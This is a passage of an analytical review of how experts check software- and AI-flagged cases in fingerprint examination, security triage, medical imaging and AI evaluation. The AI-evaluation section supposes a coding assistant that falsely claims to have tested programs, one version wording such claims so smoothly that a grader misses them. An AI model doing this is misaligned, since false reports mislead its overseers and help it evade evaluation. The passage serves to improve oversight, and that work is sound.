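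3. If there is still no match, a third examiner repeats the process. The number of rounds depends on how important the print is to the case.
4. Once someone finds a likely match, two more examiners each carry out a full analysis and comparison, without access to the other's work.
5. If those two disagree, three new examiners study the prints separately and then meet. One of them chairs the discussion, but none outranks the others. They agree on which minutiae are reliable and compare the prints again using only those.
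6. If they still disagree, the most cautious opinion prevails, which usually means "inconclusive".

A hard case can involve eight examiners. To limit the workload, the police first ask the unit that submitted the print whether it needs the last two steps. Often it doesn't, because other prints have already identified the same person.

Steps 2 and 3 protect against misses, whereas the FBI's system relies largely on one examiner to avoid them. Step 4 is the weak point because prints reach its two examiners only after someone has found a likely match. The examiners don't know who proposed the candidate or why, but they can infer that person's conclusion. The FBI tries to prevent this inference by including exclusions among the prints it sends for verification. The Dutch police could do the same by sending the two examiners some rejected first candidates.

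The rule for disagreements makes false identifications rarer, but it also loses correct ones. Suppose that 28% of examiners would wrongly identify a very close non-match, as in Koehler and Liu's harder pair, and that half would identify a borderline true match. If all five examiners judge independently and nobody changes their mind in the meeting, a print passes when the first two agree on an identification, or when they split and all three others make it:

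*chance of passing = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p³,*

where *p* is the share of examiners who would identify the pair. The false identification passes 9% of the time instead of 28%, and the borderline match passes 31% of the time instead of 50%. For a serious accusation that seems a good trade.

Gibb and Riemen offer the system as a benchmark, but they don't compare error rates before and after its introduction. They say only that the force has seen rates similar to those in the FBI's 2011 test. Each part of the workflow is sensible, but the combined effect on errors is unknown.

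### What happens when examiners disagree

*Latent Fingerprint Processing* (Kelley, Murrie and colleagues, 2016) tracked verification in 2,536 ordinary cases in Houston over two years. A second examiner generally verified every decision in violent crimes but only identifications in property crimes. The two examiners agreed in 93% of the verified cases and consulted each other on the other 82. Those consultations covered 132 prints. In 43 of these, the examiners disagreed about whether the latent print was good enough to use, and in the rest they disagreed about the comparison.

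| Result of the consultation | Prints |
|---|---|
| Exclusion became identification | 22 |
| Exclusion became inconclusive | 15 |
| Identification became inconclusive | 14 |
| Inconclusive became identification | 12 |
| Inconclusive became exclusion | 10 |
| First conclusion stood | 16 |

The verifier's view prevailed 72% of the time. Kelley and colleagues list blind verification as a change to study later, so most of these verifiers presumably knew the first examiner's conclusion and challenged it anyway. The figure doesn't measure how many other verifiers had doubts but kept quiet, or how often the verifiers were right, since nobody knew the true source of the prints.

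The most common change was from exclusion to identification, which corrected the kind of mistake that Houston didn't look for in property crimes. Nobody verified anything in 1,418 of the cases. If those cases contained mistaken exclusions at the same rate as the 913 fully verified ones, examiners missed about 34 more matches. The real number is probably lower, because some of the unverified cases may have had no usable prints.

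*Resolving Latent Conflict* (Rairden, Garrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that if the two examiners can't agree, the dispute moves up until a supervisor or the whole section decides. Only eight cases reached that stage. Houston Forensic Science Center's *OSAC Registry Compliance Form* (2026) declares that the section now meets a national standard for consultations, with exceptions. One exception is that the section doesn't plan to measure how complex a comparison is, although such a measure could help it decide which prints need a blind check.

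The Inspector General worried that one examiner might talk the other into agreeing during a discussion, and recommended that new examiners take over disputed prints. The FBI kept the discussions but now requires a written record of each dispute and a blind verification of any resulting identification. This is a reasonable compromise, because two examiners comparing notes can catch a simple oversight, and the blind verifier hasn't been swayed by the more persuasive examiner.

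### Test cases disguised as real ones

A laboratory can find out how often its final conclusions are wrong, which verification doesn't reveal, by slipping cases with known answers into its ordinary work. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a laboratory in Houston does this. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the sections it tests, invents a suspect, an address and an offence. A staff member touches a clean surface, sometimes twisting the finger to distort the print, and the division lifts the print onto a card with powder and tape. The card then reaches the laboratory the same way as real evidence from the police.

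A search can find the volunteer only if the volunteer's known prints are in the database, so Houston's laboratory put five sets of staff prints in the local fingerprint database (AFIS) under false names. If a search fails, a manager checks whether the volunteer was on the candidate list to see whether the software or the examiner missed the match. From 2015 to 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 disguised tests across six forensic disciplines, and analysts recognized 51 of them as tests.

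Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors, of both kinds, on disguised samples than on samples they knew to be tests. This supports the suspicion that open tests make examiners look more accurate than they are. They also cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing could cut error rates by up to 46%, depending on examiners' bias and the penalties they face. Houston's program has no comparison group that could confirm such a reduction.

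The tests also leave out the most dangerous searches. The staff's prints are in the state and federal databases, so Houston's tests cover only property and nonviolent crimes, whose prints its examiners search locally. Examiners never search test prints in the FBI's much larger database, where the closest look-alikes are, and no test involves the pressure of a murder case. The absence of false identifications in Houston's tests is therefore stronger evidence about burglaries than about cases like Mayfield's.

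Rare errors also take a long time to measure. Houston's laboratory used 376 test prints over two years, or about 190 a year, while its examiners handled 20,494 latent prints in 2018. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of prints lead to a false identification, the laboratory would need about 3,000 test prints without an error, which would take 16 years at 190 a year.

Misses are common enough to measure much sooner. Gardner and colleagues found that one Houston examiner reported a possible match in 13.3% of searches and another in 27.1%. The first examiner may have had harder prints, searched less productive databases (the state system produced possible matches far less often than the other two), or overlooked matches that the second would have found. Disguised tests could distinguish between these explanations. Hiding the case details or the scores would not correct a difference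 in the examiners' thresholds.

### Adding prints from innocent people

Another way to expose errors is the filler-control method, which mixes the suspect's print with fillers from people known to be innocent, as in a police line-up. The examiner compares the latent print with each of them without knowing which is the suspect's. If the examiner picks a filler, the laboratory knows at once that the conclusion is wrong. Information about the suspect also influences the examiner much less, because the examiner can't tell which print it refers to.

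*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) describes two experiments, one with 347 undergraduates and one with 105 forensic science students. After a short training video, each student judged eight latent prints, half of which came from the suspect. Some students saw only the suspect's exemplar, while others also saw three close non-matches and learned of their mistake whenever they picked one.

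| Students and outcome | Suspect's print only | With three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates: matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Undergraduates: matched the true source | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Undergraduates: correctly answered "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% |
| Forensic students: matched an innocent suspect | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Forensic students: matched the true source | 66.5% | 44.9% |
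| Forensic students: correctly answered "no match" | 70.1% | 37.2% |

The fillers protected innocent suspects mainly because participants who made a wrong match often chose a filler's print instead of the suspect's. When the true source was absent, undergraduates with fillers picked a print 73% of the time, twice as often as those without, but they usually picked a filler's. A match to the suspect was therefore stronger evidence that the suspect was the source. Undergraduates matched a guilty suspect 1.9 times as often as an innocent one without fillers, and 2.9 times as often with them. For the forensic students, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 4.6.

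The method's immediate feedback did not reduce students' overconfidence, although supporters had hoped it would reduce examiners'. With fillers, students' confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments, but without fillers the two were within about five points of each other. The students also didn't improve over the eight trials. Harder tasks tend to make people more overconfident, and this effect may have outweighed any benefit from the feedback.

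These percentages don't apply to working examiners. Nearly half of the forensic students had no fingerprint training, and nobody could answer "inconclusive", which is how professionals avoid many false identifications. Professionals would also get feedback far less often. If an examiner has a 0.2% chance of wrongly identifying each filler, three fillers per case would expose an error about once in 170 cases. One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2025 test, and an examiner with that person's rate of about 16% would pick a filler in 41% of cases. Fillers may therefore be more useful for finding unreliable examiners than for correcting the confidence of good ones.

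For a database search, a laboratory could use other candidates from the same list as fillers, giving the verifier the proposed match and three of them in random order. At most one of the four can be the source, and the software has already chosen them all for their resemblance to the latent print. A filler might be the true source if the first examiner proposed the wrong candidate, but a verifier who picked a different candidate would reveal that at least one examiner had made an error. Each verification would take four comparisons instead of one.

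The psychologists Max Guyll and Stephanie Madon have proposed a variant that keeps each comparison simple. A go-between gives the examiner two pairs of prints, one from the case and one with a known answer, without saying which is which. The examiner judges each pair separately, so the second doesn't make the first harder. The proposal hadn't been tested by 2025, and it depends on a steady supply of convincing mock pairs, which the FBI found too laborious to produce.

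## Does expertise protect people who check AI alerts in security work?

Airport screeners and computer-security analysts also judge cases that software has picked out. A screener decides whether a marked area in an X-ray image shows part of a bomb or something harmless, such as a block of cheese. An analyst decides whether an alert means that someone has broken into a network or that an employee has installed an unusual program.

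The software can flag something harmless, and a reviewer may accept it as a threat, much as a fingerprint examiner may accept a close non-match as a match. It can also clear a real threat, and the reviewer may let it through.

### Phishing emails that the AI had cleared

Many companies ask staff to report suspicious emails. Security analysts then separate phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick people into, for example, revealing passwords) from harmless newsletters. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that does a first sort of the reported emails. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

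The 167 participants were professional analysts from outside Microsoft, and each judged 25 emails that the company's employees had reported. Of these analysts, 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. The rest received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know AI was involved.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono invented mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst's queue contained one threat the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged. Bono told the second group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

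| Email | Misjudged by analysts without AI | Misjudged by analysts with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, correctly flagged | 18% | 12% |
| Threat, wrongly cleared | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 48% | 54% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a threat, professionals were nearly three times as likely to miss it. Bono also concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny, because the difference in the last row isn't statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one email that the agent had wrongly flagged, so the true effect of a false alarm could be anything from a 13-point decrease in errors to a 25-point increase.

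The agent clearly helped with harmless emails. At the rates in the table, analysts with AI would miss fewer threats than analysts without it only if the agent wrongly cleared less than about 17% of threats. In the experiment it wrongly cleared 20%, and analysts missed about the same share of all threats with AI (19%) as without it (18%).

Analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the threats than those with more experience. Bono attributes this to junior analysts spending more of their working day on reported emails. Recent practice at the exact task may matter more than seniority.

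### Alarms in the wrong place

Airport screeners often work with software that draws a frame around anything in a bag that might be explosive. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 certified screeners with a simulated version of this software and analyzed the results from 99. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 images of cabin bags. Bombs were in 12% of the bags, guns in 6% and knives in 6%. The software marked 75% of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms.

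The experimenters varied where the false alarms appeared. One group saw all 32 on harmless bags, another saw all 32 on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, and a third saw half of each. Screeners in the second and third groups missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives than those in the first. Only half of the knives in the second group, and a quarter of those in the third, were in bags with a false alarm. If screeners found the other knives as often as usual, the increase in misses for bags with a false alarm was two to four times as large.

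The screeners recognised most of these alarms as false, so trusting the software too much can't be the whole explanation. They may have examined the frame, correctly decided that it didn't show a bomb, and moved on without searching the rest of the bag. The misplaced alarms interfered less with finding guns, which are easier to spot.

Screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, depending on the group. Since the software had marked only 75%, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. But no group worked without the software, so we can't tell whether it made screeners less alert to unmarked bombs.

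Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners send every marked bag for a further search instead of deciding from the image whether the alarm is false. They report that comparable detectors raise alarms on 6% to 20% of harmless bags, which would mean roughly 600 to 2,000 unnecessary searches per 10,000 harmless bags. But a physical search would show whether the alarm was false without relying on a screener's reading of the image.

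### Does more experience help?

One kind of expertise is knowledge of AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

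When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures don't measure errors, because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The participants also weren't professionals.

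Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

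The cadets may have resisted bad advice because they were better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds. The public identified 52%, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

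Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and people who keep an answer the AI has just confirmed haven't rejected its advice. The number of trials is about what we would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted.

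A study in medicine compares levels of experience more directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a supposed AI suggesting a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
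|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions far better than the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. An incorrect rating may be only one step from the correct one on the scale, so it isn't necessarily a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated.

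In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how radiologists responded to real mistakes by a commercial AI program. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without the program, at least four weeks apart. Of the places the program wrongly flagged, the three least experienced radiologists rated 63% "certainly" normal without its help, but only 23% with it. The three most experienced rated 63% "certainly" normal both times.

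The program also helped the novices, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. It seems to have missed none of the aneurysms in the scans, so the study can't show whether experience protects people from being misled when the program misses one. Experience also doesn't remove every reason to follow an AI, since two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up even findings they doubted.

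Other evidence is mixed. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the AI was unreliable. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists seven studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work. Four found no automation bias, and the other three found much weaker evidence of it than studies of other people. The survey suggests that paid online participants, unlike professionals, have little incentive to check an AI's answer. Experience probably reduces the influence of wrong advice, but laboratories and security teams should not count on it to eliminate it.

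### When threats are rare

These experiments contained far more threats than most security work does. A quarter of the bags in Huegli and colleagues' study held a bomb or a weapon. Such bags are extremely rare at real airports. Software inserts recorded images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags, and inspectors try to smuggle test items through, but even with these additions, about 2% to 4% of bags appear to contain a threat.

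People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. They may stop searching sooner because they expect to find nothing, or they may demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

The signal detection model used earlier for fingerprints shows how large the second effect could be. If a share *p* of bags contains a threat, the threshold that produces the fewest errors in total is

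*c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.*

Suppose a screener's ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones stays fixed at a *d′* of 2.5. If half of the bags contain a threat, the best threshold is 1.25, and the screener misses 11% of the threats. If 2% of the bags do, the best threshold is 2.8, and the screener misses 62%.

This threshold makes sense only if missing a bomb is no worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the best threshold at 2% is 1.25 again. But after years of harmless bags, a screener learns that alarms are nearly always false, so experience could push the threshold in the wrong direction. The inserted images counteract this by giving screeners something to find.

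An AI's flag is also less likely to be correct when real threats are rare. Suppose a security team receives 10,000 alerts, and an AI flags 90% of the real threats and 5% of the harmless alerts.

| Real threats among 10,000 alerts | Threats flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Share of flagged alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (12%) | 1,080 | 440 | 71% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
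| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The base rate in the first row is about the same as the share of phishing emails in Bono's collection. In the second row, more than five out of six flagged alerts are false alarms, even though the AI is equally good in both rows. People who see many false alarms often start to ignore real ones too, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

We can use the error rates from Bono's experiment to estimate what human reviewers would add when 1% of the alerts are real.

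| Who checks what | Alerts reviewed | Threats found | Threats missed | False alarms after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts check everything without AI | 10,000 | 82 | 18 | about 3,500 |
| Analysts check everything with AI | 10,000 | 85 | 15 | about 1,600 |
| Analysts check only what the AI flags | 585 | 79 | 21 | about 270 |

Microsoft's product follows the last row. It closes the emails it judges harmless, and nobody reviews them. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts tend to agree with the agent's all-clears anyway. In this example, analysts who read the other 9,415 alerts would find only five or six more threats, or one for about every 1,700 alerts. That is probably a bad use of their time for ordinary phishing, but it might be worthwhile for alerts that could mean an intruder in a hospital's network.

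The numbers are based on how analysts behaved in the experiment, where a fifth of the emails were malicious. If only 1% were malicious, the prevalence effect would probably make analysts miss more threats and raise fewer false alarms than they did in the experiment.

### Facts an analyst can check

An AI's report on an alert usually contains facts and a verdict, and an analyst can check the facts much more easily than the verdict. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) saw this difference during 14 months in a university's security operations center, which they describe in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. They built an AI assistant that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six of the center's more experienced analysts used it on 108 real alerts, though three of them handled 100 of the alerts.

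In the first four weeks, the analysts tried the assistant on only three alerts because they were unwilling to rely on text that a language model might have made up. The researchers then had the assistant attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so an analyst could see, for example, whether a reputation service really listed an internet address as dangerous. Over the next two months, the analysts used the assistant on 105 alerts.

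Analysts reused at least part of the AI's text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. The AI called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same type of connection, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common these connections were there, information the AI lacked.

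Such local knowledge is an advantage of human experts, but the study can't show how often it led them to the right answer, because nobody independently investigated the alerts. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the AI's "benign" verdicts. These may all have been correct, but the phishing experiment suggests that an analyst could easily have missed a wrong one. In 26 reports, analysts also deleted the AI's statement that it was uncertain, so a later reader would have no reason to look again.

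### Reports of software flaws

AI tools also search code for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) and write reports for the program's maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a false report can take up hours of their time. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the share of vulnerability reports that proved real fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. He attributed much of the problem to careless AI-written reports, and the project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. AI models have improved much since then, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to the reports that maintainers receive now.

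More accurate reports can mean more work. If 5 of 100 reports are real, a maintainer who spends an hour checking each one wastes 95 hours and has five flaws to fix. If 50 are real, the maintainer wastes 50 hours but has 50 flaws to fix, and a repair may take much longer than an hour.

A maintainer has a great advantage over a fingerprint examiner because a reported flaw can often be reproduced. If the report says that a certain input makes the program crash, the maintainer can try that input in an isolated environment and see whether it does, and the result doesn't depend on how confident the report sounds. An examiner can't recreate the touch that left a print. The FBI's examiners discovered their mistake about Brandon Mayfield only because the Spanish police found the man who had left the print.

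Expertise should be less critical, and automation bias less dangerous, when alerts are easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced people's over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A project can make checking easier by asking for a working test with every report and running it automatically before anyone reads the text. That moves much of the work from the maintainer to the sender.

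However, trying to reproduce a reported flaw doesn't always show whether it is dangerous. A test may miss a real flaw because the maintainer used the wrong version or settings. A test may also trigger a real crash that no attacker could cause, for instance if an AI wrote the test to use a piece of code in a way the finished program never does.

### What a test can't settle

Once a maintainer has reproduced a flaw, someone still has to judge how serious it is, which depends on who could reach the vulnerable code, how many people use the feature, and what an attacker would gain. Two competent maintainers can agree that a program crashes but disagree about how urgently to fix it. An AI's confident "critical" rating could influence that judgment in the same way as a wrong rating influenced the radiologists.

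A simple precaution is to have the maintainer rate the severity before seeing the AI's rating. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Fingerprint examiners have a similar rule, that they should study the latent print before they see an exemplar. The precaution adds little work when the maintainer is already reviewing the report.

Deciding what to examine first is harder, because a test can expose a mistake only if somebody runs it. Analysts with Bono's AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute as those without it. He estimates that 83% of this gain came from giving them only the emails the agent had flagged, and 17% from showing them its verdicts and explanations. Most of the benefit therefore comes from skipping the emails the agent didn't flag, just as fingerprint laboratories save time by ignoring candidates ranked 11 to 20.

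A team can check some of the cleared alerts at random, but because threats are rare, this can take a long time to reveal a problem. In the example with 10,000 alerts and a 1% base rate, the AI wrongly clears 10 threats among 9,415 alerts. If analysts reread 500 of these alerts and recognise 54% of the threats they see, they have about a 25% chance of finding at least one. Planting known threats among the cleared alerts, as airports do with X-ray images, would show much sooner how many threats the analysts overlook, but not how many real ones the AI has cleared.

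## How well can experts check AI outputs when they evaluate AI systems?

An AI evaluation gives a system tasks, checks its answers or actions, and produces a score (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*). A program can check some answers, but someone has to read the others, which takes too long when there are thousands of outputs. Developers can have a second AI, called a grader, read all the outputs first and pass a small portion to human experts.

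### How the grader makes a candidate list

Suppose a company wants to know how often its coding assistant falsely claims to have tested a program. The company collects 10,000 transcripts of the assistant's work and has a grader score each one for signs of a false claim.

| Fingerprint search | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Software scores millions of exemplars for similarity to the latent print | A grader scores 10,000 transcripts for signs of a false report |
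| The examiner receives the top 20 | Reviewers receive the top 200 |
| The examiner decides whether any candidate is the source | Reviewers decide which transcripts contain a false report |
| Nobody compares the other exemplars | Nobody reads the other 9,800 transcripts |
| A missed source looks like a fruitless search | A missed false report looks like honest work |

If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a false report, the grader might rank 70 of them in its top 200, and reviewers might confirm 63 of those. The company would then report a rate of 0.63%, when the true rate is 1%.

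The error matters more when the company compares two assistants. Suppose the second also makes 100 false reports, but words them so smoothly that the grader puts only 35 in the top 200. Reviewers confirm about 32, so it looks twice as honest as the first. Even if the reviewers also read 500 of the remaining transcripts at random, they would find only one or two more false reports from the first assistant and about three from the second, too few to reveal the mistake.

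Reviewers have to read all 200 flagged transcripts, because any number of them may contain a false report. An examiner working through a candidate list has a reason to stop after finding the source of a latent print, since the print has only one source.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes a real list of this kind, though it covered scientific papers. A widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, had found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics research. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few entries about papers he knew. The first was about a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and therefore not an error. Durrett reports that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own mistakes, which experts spotted quickly.

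Experts can evidently reject errors that an AI has wrongly flagged, at least in their own specialty. But Torrey checked too few entries to show what share of the 872 were wrong, and the list doesn't show how many real errors were missed. The project screened about 50,000 papers for superficial signs such as plagiarism but examined only 659 in detail.

Developers can check a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to danger, does this with 400 responses. Two experts judged each response separately and then settled their disagreements. In one part of the test, they failed 51 of 100 responses. GPT-5, the grader that agreed with them most often, passed three of those 51 (5.9%). With so few cases, its true rate of wrong passes could be from about 1% to 16%. At the observed rate, a developer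 who used it on 10,000 similar responses and reviewed only the ones it failed would miss roughly 300 wrong passes.

### Graders whose verdicts depend on the order

In many evaluations, a grader chooses the better of two answers. Unlike a candidate's rank on a fingerprint list, which is evidence about whether the candidate is the source, the order of the answers is arbitrary, so any influence it has on the grader is an error. Researchers measure this influence by presenting each pair twice, with the answers swapped.

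In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), graders gave the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons after the order of the two answers was swapped. They chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% and whichever came second in 4.2%. The rest presumably include cases where the grader declared a tie in one of the two orders.

Whether a grader prefers the first or second answer can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), where the same model compared summaries in both orders, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 273 cases and whichever came first both times in 27. A developer therefore can't measure a grader's preference on one task and use that measurement to correct for it on another.

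More capable models are usually less biased by the order of the answers they grade. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far a grader's rate of choosing the first answer is from 50%. The difference was 19.2 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, and 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger one.

A grader can be unreliable even with a perfect score on this measure. If it always chose the first answer on half of the questions and the second on the other half, the two preferences would cancel out, even though the order of the answers had decided every verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini came close to this. It had no significant preference for either position overall, but the order significantly affected its verdicts on 24 of the 29 questions.

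The order in which a grader reads two options can also keep it from spotting a flaw it is able to recognise. *Tampered ML* (2026) asks models to choose between the original design of a machine-learning study and a version with a planted flaw. Models often chose the original in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, according to another AI.

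An answer's position had only a small effect in a test with longer lists. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had graders rank five answers at a time. Depending on its position, an answer had a 17.9% to 22.4% chance of being ranked first, compared with 20% if position made no difference. The study shuffled the answers each time so that no AI system would benefit from a good position, but shuffling doesn't make any single ranking more accurate.

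A developer could send every pair with conflicting verdicts to a human expert, but at the rate in *PRIMEAPE*, that would be about 3,500 of every 10,000 comparisons. The expert also wouldn't see cases where the grader is consistently wrong. For example, GPT-5 favoured answers from an older OpenAI model, GPT-4, by 11 percentage points, and swapping the order of the answers can't reveal a preference like that.

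### Seeing the AI's recommendation first

A reviewer who receives a flagged transcript may also see the grader's score, a critique or a recommended verdict. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how AI recommendations affect choices from a short list. Their 528 participants, recruited online, screened job applicants and had no special expertise in evaluating AI.

Each participant had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for an interview. Two of the applicants were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The experimenters had matched these four for quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the simulated AI never recommended that person. The table shows how often participants choosing for high-status jobs picked both white applicants and one of the two Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants.

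| Recommendations | Share of recommendations that favoured white applicants | Participants who chose more white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None given | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Completely biased toward white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

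The participants followed the AI almost exactly. Even among those who rated its recommendations as poor, the share who chose more white applicants fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI was completely biased toward the other group.

However, the design made the recommendations unusually powerful. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, and choosing three of them forced participants to favour one group. Someone who gave the AI just enough weight to break a tie would have followed it every time. The experiment therefore shows that a recommendation can decide a close call, but not that people would accept a bad applicant over a good one. Participants usually rejected the unqualified applicant, and the researchers excluded the 15% or so of trials in which they didn't.

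Reviewers of AI outputs face many close calls, such as whether an answer is evasive or merely cautious, so a grader's score could influence them in the same way. Experience might reduce the effect without removing it, as it did for the radiologists who received wrong suggestions about mammograms. Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving expert evaluators transcripts with known faults and randomly varying each transcript's displayed score and place in the queue.

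### How often experts agree without help

Reviewers may disagree with each other even if they never see the grader's opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured this in August 2026 with ten AI safety researchers who had six months to four years of experience. The researchers rated 135 AI-written research proposals, four researchers to each proposal, then discussed their ratings in pairs and could revise them.

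Baig and colleagues used the ratings to work out which of two proposals each researcher preferred. They then checked how often that preference matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Guessing would produce a match half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
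| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, discussion did not bring researchers' judgments closer to those of outsiders. Only the strongly confident judgments clearly beat chance afterwards, and they made up less than a fifth of the total. A team that lets two reviewers talk until they agree may therefore get a verdict that another equally qualified pair wouldn't share.

The discussions show why agreement is hard to reach. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful colleague can correct such mistakes. But more careful reading wouldn't settle the 23% in which the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, or the 21% in which they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

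For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Because these were the clearest cases, the same agreement shouldn't be expected from reviewers who judge everything a grader sends them.

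We can estimate how accurate the individual experts are if we assume that one proposal in each pair really is better and that experts make independent errors. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*agreement = q² + (1 − q)²,*

where *q* is each expert's chance of being right. Agreement of 77% implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time. Agreement of 53%, the figure for all pairs before discussion, implies only 62%. If experts share the same misconceptions, they are less accurate than this.

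The experts might have done better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. This matches the published schedule, in which they had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 AI models that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because if all 19 had guessed on 92 pairs, we would expect the luckiest to score about 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more computing time to reason, and by a similar amount when it rated proposals one at a time, which makes pure luck less likely.

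Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed these models' stated probabilities, by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

### When the experts' answer is wrong

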